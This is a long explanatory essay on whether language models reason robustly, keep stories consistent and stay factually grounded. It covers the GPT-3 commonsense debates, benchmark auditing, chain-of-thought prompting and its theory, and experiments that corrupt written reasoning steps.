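# Do large language models reason robustly, keep narratives consistent and stay grounded in fact?

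## What would it mean for a language model to reason robustly, tell a consistent story and be grounded?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They write grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject. Since OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, people have disputed whether the models' reasoning is sound and stays sound when the same problem is put in another form, whether their accounts of events are consistent from beginning to end, and whether what they write is true. Answering any of these questions requires a definition precise enough to test and some knowledge of how a model produces text.

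### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly three-quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. A 750-word essay takes about 1,000 such steps.

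Most leading models are transformers, a design in which each token draws information from other tokens through an operation called attention. For example, the network can use a nearby "river" to interpret "bank" (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). A model's context window is the amount of text it can work with at once. The question, any supplied documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output must all fit inside it.

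Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. In this second stage, reasoning models learn to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

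People can prefer a model's answers even when some of them are untrue. Türkoğlu recounts OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, in which human raters preferred the answers of a small instruction-trained model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks that confined the model to a supplied text, the preferred model still added information that the text did not contain 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

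One question can get different answers because the choice of each token normally involves chance. The network gives every candidate token *i* a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. *T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best-scoring token. At a temperature of zero, the software takes that token, so the same question should give the same answer every time.

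In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent a Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because of rounding. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and limited-precision addition gives slightly different totals in different orders. That difference is enough to reverse a near-tie between two tokens, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from the changed text. When He used code that kept the order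 of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Most people use a language model as part of a larger system. Software in that system can run a web search or a program and place the result in the model's context window. Türkoğlu describes an early system that looked up world leaders in a 2016 copy of Wikipedia. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Replacing that copy with a newer one changed the answers without any retraining. A test score therefore reflects the model together with its tools and settings.

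### Three properties that a test can check

A model reasons robustly if it still answers correctly after changes that don't alter the problem or its difficulty, such as new wording, new numbers, a different order of facts or an irrelevant extra sentence. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures one form of robustness as accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model that scores 80% on the originals and 60% on the paraphrases gets 0.75. A model that scores 20% on both gets 1, so the ratio means little without the accuracy scores.

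*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies failures by the kind of reasoning involved and the kind of failure. The reasoning can be embodied (about physical surroundings), informal (everyday and social judgement) or formal (logic, mathematics, code). Fundamental failures stem from how models work and appear across many tasks, while application-specific limitations belong to one domain. In a robustness failure, a model's performance looks adequate but changes with minor variations in the task, so a single test can easily miss the problem.

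Narrative consistency is the absence of contradiction within a text. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, state this in logical form. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of statements that a story presents as true. A statement $\phi$ in that set is a continuity error if the remaining statements imply its opposite:

$$\mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi\} \implies \neg\phi$$

They add that readers usually need common sense as well as the text to draw the implication. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts contradictions into five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, the rules and setting of the world, factual detail, and narrative style. In one of its examples, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. Readers need to know the period to spot the contradiction, because nothing in the passage rules out iPhones.

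Grounding has three senses. In the first, factual grounding, the world or reliable evidence supports a statement. In the second, faithfulness, a particular document that the model received supports it. The third, symbol grounding, is the connection between words and the things they stand for, and philosophers dispute whether a system that has learned only from text can have it.

The word "hallucination" covers failures of both truth and faithfulness to a source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two and notes that the field still lacks agreed definitions, so hallucination rates from two tests may not be comparable. A faithful summary of a mistaken article, for example, is false. Conversely, Türkoğlu mentions a retrieval system that sometimes answered correctly when none of the documents it had found contained the answer.

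### One short story with three faults

Suppose a model writes this:

> Ana, an only child, took the night train to Sydney, the capital of Australia. At the station she bought three boxes of twelve pencils for her pupils. She gave eight pencils to a boy on the platform, which left her with twenty-six. That evening she rang her brother to tell him about it.

The arithmetic is wrong, because three boxes of twelve make 36 pencils, and 36 minus 8 is 28. If the model had written "twenty-eight", that alone would not have shown robust reasoning, since the same problem could have been in its training data. A tester would change the three boxes to four, which makes the answer 40, or add that five of the pencils were red, which leaves the answer at 28.

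The brother contradicts the first sentence. Each sentence is fine on its own, and they conflict only if the reader assumes that an only child has no siblings, which the story never states. A generous reader might suppose that the brother is a half-brother who grew up elsewhere. People who label stories for a test have to decide how readily to accept such explanations.

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong, because the capital is Canberra. In a novel about an invented Australia, "Sydney" would not be an error, and the story's consistency would not depend on which city it named. If the model were summarising a brochure that made the same mistake, a faithful summary would repeat "Sydney" even though it is false, and correcting it to "Canberra" would make the summary unfaithful. Correcting the text would also not settle whether the word "pencil" means anything to the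 model.

Fluent prose hides these faults because fluency depends largely on how well words fit the words around them. "Twenty-six" fits its sentence as well as "twenty-eight" does. Sydney sounds plausible because it is Australia's best-known city, and the call sounds plausible because people do ring their brothers. To find the faults, a reader has to do a calculation that the story leaves out, remember a phrase from three sentences earlier, or know something about Australia. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users trust incorrect outputs because they sound fluent and confident.

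### How tests work, and what spoils them

The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. It is easy to run and repeat, but it usually puts each problem in only one form. Researchers can address this by also testing altered copies. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of every task. Ahuja and colleagues took human-written stories and changed the later acts to contradict a fact established in the first, so they knew where the contradiction was.

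Essays and new stories have no answer key, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Li and colleagues use a judge that extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes the text behind each contradiction it reports, so a person can check the verdict.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, inflates scores. One way to look for it is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ended. Türkoğlu cites LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, on which some models did sharply worse on the later problems. Filters that search for overlapping text miss paraphrased copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most developers do not track or disclose contamination.

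Faulty questions usually lower models' scores. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks. One faulty school-level problem puts cows in ten stalls and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". On most of the benchmarks, bad questions or wrong answer keys caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. The models still made real mistakes on the cleaned benchmarks, even on simple tasks. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", and most of the models tested in January 2025 misidentified what "it" was.

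Harder and newer tests have the same problem. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), reviewers checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines. They passed 668 as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models' accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), expert auditors examined 152 supposed model errors on three benchmarks drawn from public sources and traced 148 to the benchmark or the grader. With the flawed questions removed and the grading corrected, scores rose by 46 points on average, to between 85% and 95%.

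Flawed test questions seem to distort rankings less than absolute scores. In the medical study *From Small to Large* (2026), removing 125 questions that a model had flagged raised every tested model's accuracy by two or three points, but its only effect on the order of the twelve models was to separate two that had tied. The stronger a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that may come from flaws in the test, so a low failure rate on an unaudited benchmark is weak evidence that the model still fails.

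Judges err as well. Türkoğlu cites a comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs without a tie, but on closer to 70% when the two models were of similar quality. Judges could also favour the answer shown first, or the longer one. When a judge reads a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words at once, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story, according to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026). Errors per 10,000 words, a common measure, would then fall with length even if the writing got no more consistent.

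### Doing it once, doing it usually, doing it as people do

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ and every time with probability $p^k$. With *p* = 0.8 and five attempts, these probabilities are 99.97% and 33%. In the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol with tools averaged 79% over four attempts on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, but solved 91% of the questions at least once. The 91% figure measures capability, or what the model can do, but it is a poor guide to what a user gets from a single request.

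Definitions of reliability differ on whether to include accuracy. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, include it along with consistency and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out and ask whether a system behaves the same way across runs, withstands perturbations, fails predictably and limits the harm when it fails. Predictable failure includes calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Their measure of consistency for one task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the system's success rate on that task. It is 1 for a system that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Separating accuracy from reliability is more useful for judging progress, because a model can become more accurate without becoming more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents (models that act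 through tools) five times on each task and found that agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on its use. If a computer can check each proof, one correct proof in a thousand attempts is enough. An unattended system that issues refunds needs to be right nearly every time.

Whether a model reasons as people do is a separate question about process. A pocket calculator correctly subtracts 8 from 36 without reasoning like a person, and a tired teacher who miscounts the remaining pencils as twenty-six has still reasoned. Song and colleagues define failures by a model's outputs and leave open whether models reason like humans. Concluding that a model cannot reason because it answered "twenty-six", or that it understands quantity because it correctly answered "twenty-eight", requires further evidence about how the network arrived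 at the number.

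## What did GPT-3 show in 2020, and why did observers disagree about it?

In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Until then, developers who wanted a model to answer trivia questions or compare two sentences usually trained it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested whether a large enough model could instead pick up a task from a few lines of text. GPT-3 could do this for some tasks, but did no better than chance on others. People who tried it that summer drew opposite conclusions from similar output.

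### Setting a task with a prompt

One test used words with stray characters between the letters. The prompt read "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:", followed by a garbled word such as "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =". GPT-3 had to continue the text with "reciprocal".

With only the instruction and the garbled word (zero-shot prompting), GPT-3 solved about 8% of the items. One solved example (one-shot) raised the score to 45%, and 100 solved examples (few-shot) raised it to 67%. The network's weights didn't change, so all of the improvement came from the text in the context window. For most tasks, few-shot meant 10 to 100 examples, because GPT-3's window held only 2,048 tokens.

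The examples in the prompt may have taught GPT-3 a new task or helped it recognise one from its training. Brown and colleagues thought that unscrambling words was probably new to the model, since such puzzles are rare on the web, but they left the general question open. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, the examples seem mostly to have shown what kind of answer the testers wanted. Without them, the model has no indication that only one word is missing, so it may start a longer continuation. GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86% with several in a fill-in-the-blank format. The previous record was 68%.

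### Where GPT-3 did well and where it failed

Few-shot GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right. With three-digit numbers, it scored 80% on addition and 94% on subtraction. Accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and to 9 or 10% with five. If the model had made errors at a constant rate per digit, 80% on three-digit addition would have meant roughly 69% on five-digit addition. The much steeper fall suggests that GPT-3 had not learned a method that works on longer numbers.

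GPT-3 may have memorised the answers to short sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, although they searched for only two ways of writing each problem. They also found that GPT-3 often forgot to carry a 1, a mistake that comes from calculating rather than recalling an answer. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) includes a short case study that suggests memorisation instead. GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321, a pair that probably appears often on the web. When the testers dropped the last digit of the second number, it gave the same answer, 99999999, although the correct sum is 21111110. One pair of sums is too little evidence to show which explanation is right, and GPT-3 could have recalled well-known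 sums while calculating ordinary ones badly.

GPT-3 did worst on some tasks that require comparing two pieces of text. In one, called Word-in-Context, a model sees two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word means the same in both. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, while guessing would score 50%, and none of the other phrasings the researchers tried produced a strong result. On adversarial inference questions, which people had written to fool language models, smaller models performed at chance and GPT-3 did only slightly better. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 may do poorly on tasks that call for looking back and comparing because it processes text from left to right.

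The researchers also reported other weaknesses. GPT-3's longer texts sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence, contradicted themselves or included sentences that did not follow from what came before. It had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" It had no experience of the physical world, and its training gave every token equal weight, however little it mattered to the meaning. Because of a software bug, some test questions had stayed in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers compared scores with and without the suspect questions and found little difference on most tests.

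The gap between fluency and truth is clearest in an experiment where about 80 people judged whether short news articles were written by a person or by GPT-3. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Only 12% correctly identified GPT-3's most convincing article, a report on a split in the United Methodist Church. The article says that in an earlier split, in 1968, a tenth of the members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church actually merged with the Methodists that year.

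### Enthusiasm

OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and many posted its output. Literary Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems* reprinted a detective parody and a poem about Elon Musk in the style of Dr. Seuss. The writer Gwern Branwen collected poems, puns, science fiction and literary parodies in *GPT-3*, a long page of experiments begun that June. He had earlier trained GPT-2 specifically to write poetry, and found that GPT-3 wrote better poems without such training. He called GPT-3's samples "creative, witty, deep".

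*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a bigger model and more data. Several expected still larger models to be better at learning new skills from a few examples.

Fiction is an easy test of reasoning because a story can go almost anywhere and users can discard dull attempts. People on the online forum LessWrong tried a stricter test. Through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, they asked GPT-3 the questions that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failures. One user set the scene as an interview with Stephen Hawking, who would answer "clearly and correctly". Writing as Hawking, GPT-3 correctly answered that two plates with one cookie each hold two cookies, that a falling anvil crushes a foot and that drinking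 hydrochloric acid is fatal. When asked how many cookies three plates with one cookie each hold, it answered eight. It then wrote the interviewer's next line, which corrected the answer to three.

The user judged GPT-3 by its best output, and concluded that it had more knowledge than its answers showed and that Marcus had been wrong. Another contributor did the same after giving it a logic puzzle with invented words. That contributor liked the first continuation and got nonsense on several further attempts, but still decided that GPT-3 could do sophisticated logic but was imitating a less clever writer.

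### Marcus and Davis's objection

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, judged it by its mistakes. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Marcus and Davis, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in August 2020, gave examples such as these:

- A thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."
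- A dining table is too wide for the doorway to the living room. GPT-3's solution was to remove the door, by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half.
- A party guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 explained that "it kept falling on the floor" and moved on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

They argued that GPT-3 had learned how words go together and nothing about the world. In their view, GPT-3 had the drinker die because people in stories who drink something they can't smell often die, and it never worked out whether grape juice is harmful. The same year, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the related argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

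Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless" and warned readers not to treat the collection as a benchmark. They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly, keeping no record of them. The totals therefore don't measure how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary requests.

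In one test, a narrator has a meeting at 3:30 and a train to catch at 4:30. GPT-3 had the narrator reach the station at 4:05 and then regret missing the train. In another, a hotel keeper tells a walker that Gloucester, the town with the huge Masonic lodge, is too far. Many lines later, the distracted walker looks up and sees a Masonic lodge. GPT-3 correctly inferred that the walker was in Gloucester and had gone too far. Marcus and Davis counted this among its more impressive successes.

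The full list also shows how much the results depended on the temperature setting. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature zero and once with more randomness. GPT-3 succeeded in 48 of 82 tests at temperature zero and 23 of 75 with more randomness, on largely the same prompts. For two of the three examples above, it gave a good answer at the other setting, but the article printed only the failures. With more randomness, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart. At temperature zero, it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. It failed the grape juice prompt at both settings.

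Even an accidental space at the end of a prompt could change GPT-3's answer. In one test, GPT-3 had to give the size of a jury after 38 of 60 potential jurors were released. It correctly answered 22 when the prompt had no trailing space, but answered "twelve" when it did.

### What a good or a bad answer proves

Users who had spent weeks with GPT-3 thought that such tests mostly measured the tester's skill. In *GPT-3* (2020), a July blog post, an early user found that slight variations in a story prompt could radically change the quality of the results. On this view, a failure shows only that the prompt did not work. Branwen made the point more generally in a tweet quoted in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that when GPT-3 failed, he nearly always found another prompt and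 other settings that worked.

Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They showed that GPT-3 answered the grape-juice question correctly when the prompt began with a long introduction about dangerous and harmless mixtures and offered two answers to choose from. But they objected that a user who does not already know the correct answer cannot tell which wording will produce it.

Branwen's principle is sound when the answer is too specific to be a lucky guess and too unusual to have come from memory. It is weaker in the grape-juice case, where a random choice between "dangerous" and "safe" would be right half the time. If someone keeps rewording a question until the answer looks right, the result partly reflects that person's own knowledge. Rewording also had not helped on Word-in-Context.

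Marcus and Davis objected that GPT-3 was unreliable, and the evidence supports them on this. A model whose answer changes with a trailing space is not robust by any ordinary standard. But they also claimed that GPT-3 never infers anything about the world. Its failures can't establish that, because the prompts were chosen after a version of the model had already failed them and for that reason, and the walker's arrival in Gloucester is hard to explain without some inference. Much of the dispute came from confusing whether GPT-3 could do a task with whether it could do it reliably.

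### Did someone correct the answers by hand?

By early 2022, GPT-3 was getting many of the published questions right. In January, Gary Smith, an economist and critic of AI, asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. In March, both answers advised against walking downstairs that way. GPT-3 also continued Marcus and Davis's table and cigarette prompts sensibly. A few of its evasive answers to Smith's new questions became clear ones overnight.

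Smith knew that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to help train the model, and he suspected them of writing good answers to questions that critics had published. OpenAI told the reporter Katyanna Quach that it did not hire people to edit generated answers, and Smith later said he had been mistaken. The contractors had produced training material for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and that training improved answers to many kinds of question, including ones that no critic had published. The overnight changes were probably due to chance. Another user asked GPT-3 one of Smith's questions, whether to light a campfire with a match or a bat, several times in a row. Some answers recommended the match, and one accepted either.

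Smith's suspicion about the method was wrong, but he had noticed a real difficulty in interpreting later successes. Once a failure is famous, a model that later succeeds on the same prompt might be reasoning better, or it might have been trained on text about the failure.

### Alexander's bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that larger models would fix errors of this kind. He had noticed that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, muddled the details of complicated requests, and he expected a slightly better language model to solve most of the problem. A reader, Vitor, replied that such errors showed that the systems lacked an internal model of the world, and offered to bet that the errors would persist. *My Bet* announces that Alexander accepted a three-year bet.

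The bet arose from pictures, but Alexander argued for it with text. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and counted between five and seven good answers, depending on how strictly one marks them. When asked how many cookies were on four plates with one cookie each, GPT-2 had answered 24, and the newer model answered four. Then he tried the six prompts from Marcus and Davis's article and gave the model 4.5 out of 6. Its completions now had someone take a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste, and remove the legs of the table. The model still had a lawyer go to court in a bathing suit, though it added that this would normally be inappropriate. Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each original and found no sign that OpenAI had inserted the published answers.

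Alexander thought some of the remaining failures were reasonable continuations of the text. GPT-3 had completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English. When Alexander asked for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English". A test of reasoning therefore has to make clear that the model should answer correctly, not just continue the text.

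Davis and Marcus (2022) responded within days in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointing out that Alexander had taken six of the about 80 distinct examples in their original tests. They later wrote in Communications of the ACM that his conclusion seemed reasonable at first sight but that the comparison had several problems. Two of his four clear successes, the table and the cigarette, were prompts that GPT-3 had already answered well at one setting in 2020. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 to follow instructions by then, so his results can't show how much of the improvement came from size.

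Alexander argued that the mistakes Marcus listed were poor evidence of a permanent barrier, because they kept disappearing within a year or two. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus; a chatbot might stop making every mistake on a critic's list and still lack something that people have. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he added that people too have only messy patterns of thought that, at their best, approximate a model of the world. For comparison, he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old.

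*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 post, reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. But models kept making the same general kind of error. In January 2025, most still failed Vendrow and colleagues' question about coffee stirred with a pen.

A reader commenting on the GPT-4 post suspected that OpenAI had included the famous questions in the training data, and proposed changing their wording and context. Another commenter had already done this with a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. The sample is very small, but it tests the suspicion directly, because a model that had only memorised the published answers should get the altered questions wrong.

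## Why does writing out steps help, and do the steps show how the answer was reached?

People who tried GPT-3 in 2020 found that a different prompt could turn a wrong answer into a right one, and they searched for good wordings one question at a time. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that showing the working as well as the answer in the prompt's examples helped with many problems at once. Developers have since trained models to write out their working without any examples. There is a good computational explanation of why this helps, but the evidence is mixed on whether the working is a true record of how the model reached its answer.

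### One prompt and its effect

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of few-shot prompt. Both included an example asking how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example gave only the answer, 11, the model wrongly answered 27. When the example also explained that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

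Eight worked examples of this kind raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models did not improve. A PaLM with 8 billion weights fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and the researchers found that small models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. Steps also made no difference on problems that need a single operation, where the largest PaLM already scored 94.1% without them. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5% with steps.

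Three control experiments on LaMDA, another Google model, narrow down the cause. LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems without steps and 14.3% with them. It scored 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before its answer, 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, and 6.1% when it gave the answer first and the steps afterwards. The steps therefore helped only when they had content and came before the answer.

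Wei and colleagues also read the steps behind 50 of LaMDA's correct answers, and the steps were sound in all but one or two cases. In one exception, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. LaMDA calculated that each group has 12 penguins and then gave 12 as the answer, without subtracting. It was right only because the remaining third is also 12. Such luck is rare when the answer can be any number, but much more common with multiple-choice or yes-no questions.

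### Why a fixed stack of layers needs the steps

A transformer is a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer takes the results of the layer below and does many calculations in parallel. If one calculation needs the result of another, it has to happen in a higher layer. A network with *L* layers can therefore do only about *L* steps that each depend on the one before, however hard the question is, before it produces a token. A longer question adds calculations to each layer but doesn't increase the number of layers.

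Once the software has added the new token to the text, the network starts again at the first layer and can read that token, so a result from the last layer is now available to the first. A model with $L$ layers that writes *n* intermediate tokens can therefore do up to about $(n+1) \times L$ layers of work in sequence.

Suppose a model has to answer 347 × 86 without writing out any steps. The answer is 29,842, and the model writes it from left to right, so it needs the 2 first. That digit depends on the whole question. Changing 86 to 87, for example, gives 30,189, which starts with a 3. The model therefore has to complete every multiplication and carry that affects the first digit in a single pass through its layers.

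With steps, the same model can write:

- 347 × 6: 7 × 6 = 42, write 2 and carry 4; 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, write 8 and carry 2; 3 × 6 + 2 = 20. Result: 2,082.
- 347 × 80: 7 × 8 = 56, write 6 and carry 5; 4 × 8 + 5 = 37, write 7 and carry 3; 3 × 8 + 3 = 27. With the zero added: 27,760.
- 2,082 + 27,760 = 29,842.

Each step now takes a one-digit multiplication or a short addition, and the earlier results are there in the text to read. This also suggests why the dots didn't help LaMDA. A dot gives the network another pass, but it brings no result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. (LaMDA had no training in using dots, so the control can't show that no model could learn to.)

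### What the theorems prove

Theorists have made this argument exact by asking which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve as the input grows. Feng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that for any number of layers, there is a length beyond which no transformer of reasonable width can evaluate arithmetic expressions with nested brackets unless it writes out intermediate steps. The proof assumes a conjecture that specialists widely believe, roughly that circuits of fixed depth can't do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can.

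How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, distinguished three cases:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for 1,000 tokens), the model gains little. By the usual conjectures, it still can't always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.
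- If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of its current state.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows in the same way.

Following five cups through a long series of shuffles is a problem of the second kind. Each shuffle acts on the arrangement the previous one left, and theorists widely conjecture that no circuit of fixed depth can track the cups through series of every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of shuffles, for instance by writing down the new arrangement after each one. Proofs of such results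 typically use the written tokens like a computer's memory, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). At each step, the network reads the recorded state, performs one operation and writes down the new state.

These theorems concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training will find that setting. They also don't rule out a large network getting 347 × 86 right in one pass, because the limits apply only as problems grow without bound.

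Evidence from a real model fits the theory, but it also fits another explanation. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early test of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, in which the success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. A shortage of layers could cause this, but so could a fixed chance of getting each operation wrong.

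The argument doesn't require the intermediate steps to be words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run their internal results through the same layers several times before producing a token. It cites a proof that such a network can compute anything a deterministic chain of thought can, using as many passes as the chain has steps. The network could therefore reason at length without producing any steps that people could read.

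### How developers train a model to reason in steps

Prompting draws on whatever worked solutions a model met in pretraining. A reasoning model gets further training on its own attempts, by reinforcement learning. One common version works like this:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, and writes several solutions. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. The program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code if the task was to write some. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0.
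3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the better attempts slightly more likely and those of the worse attempts slightly less likely.

If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ out of $k$, the adjustment is proportional to

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

With eight attempts and two successes, the average is 0.25. Each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time. Over many problems, behaviors that lead to correct answers become more common. These can include checking a result or dropping a method that isn't working, even if nobody wrote an example of them.

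The reward in this version depends only on the final answer, so LaMDA's solution to the penguin problem would have earned the full reward despite the missing subtraction. This training favours steps that help the model reach correct answers, but it doesn't directly favour steps that accurately describe how the model got there.

### What happens when someone corrupts a step

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a written step by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *Fragile Thoughts* with 13 models and GSM8K problems. They gave each model a problem and the beginning of a solution, and asked it to finish the solution. They compared accuracy after a correct beginning with accuracy after an altered one, using 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration.

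| Change to the supplied steps | Average fall in accuracy (points) | Largest fall | Fall for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calculation given a wrong result | 18 | 58 (Ministral 3B) | 7 |
| A result converted to other units | 9 | 33 (Ministral 3B) | 8 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 3 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0 |
| Some steps left out | 2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks added | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) | 0 |

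The smaller models clearly used the steps. When one calculation in the steps was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, which has about 3 billion weights, and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives away half of his buttons. The altered solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. If the model had worked out the answer separately, the wrong total would not have changed its answer.

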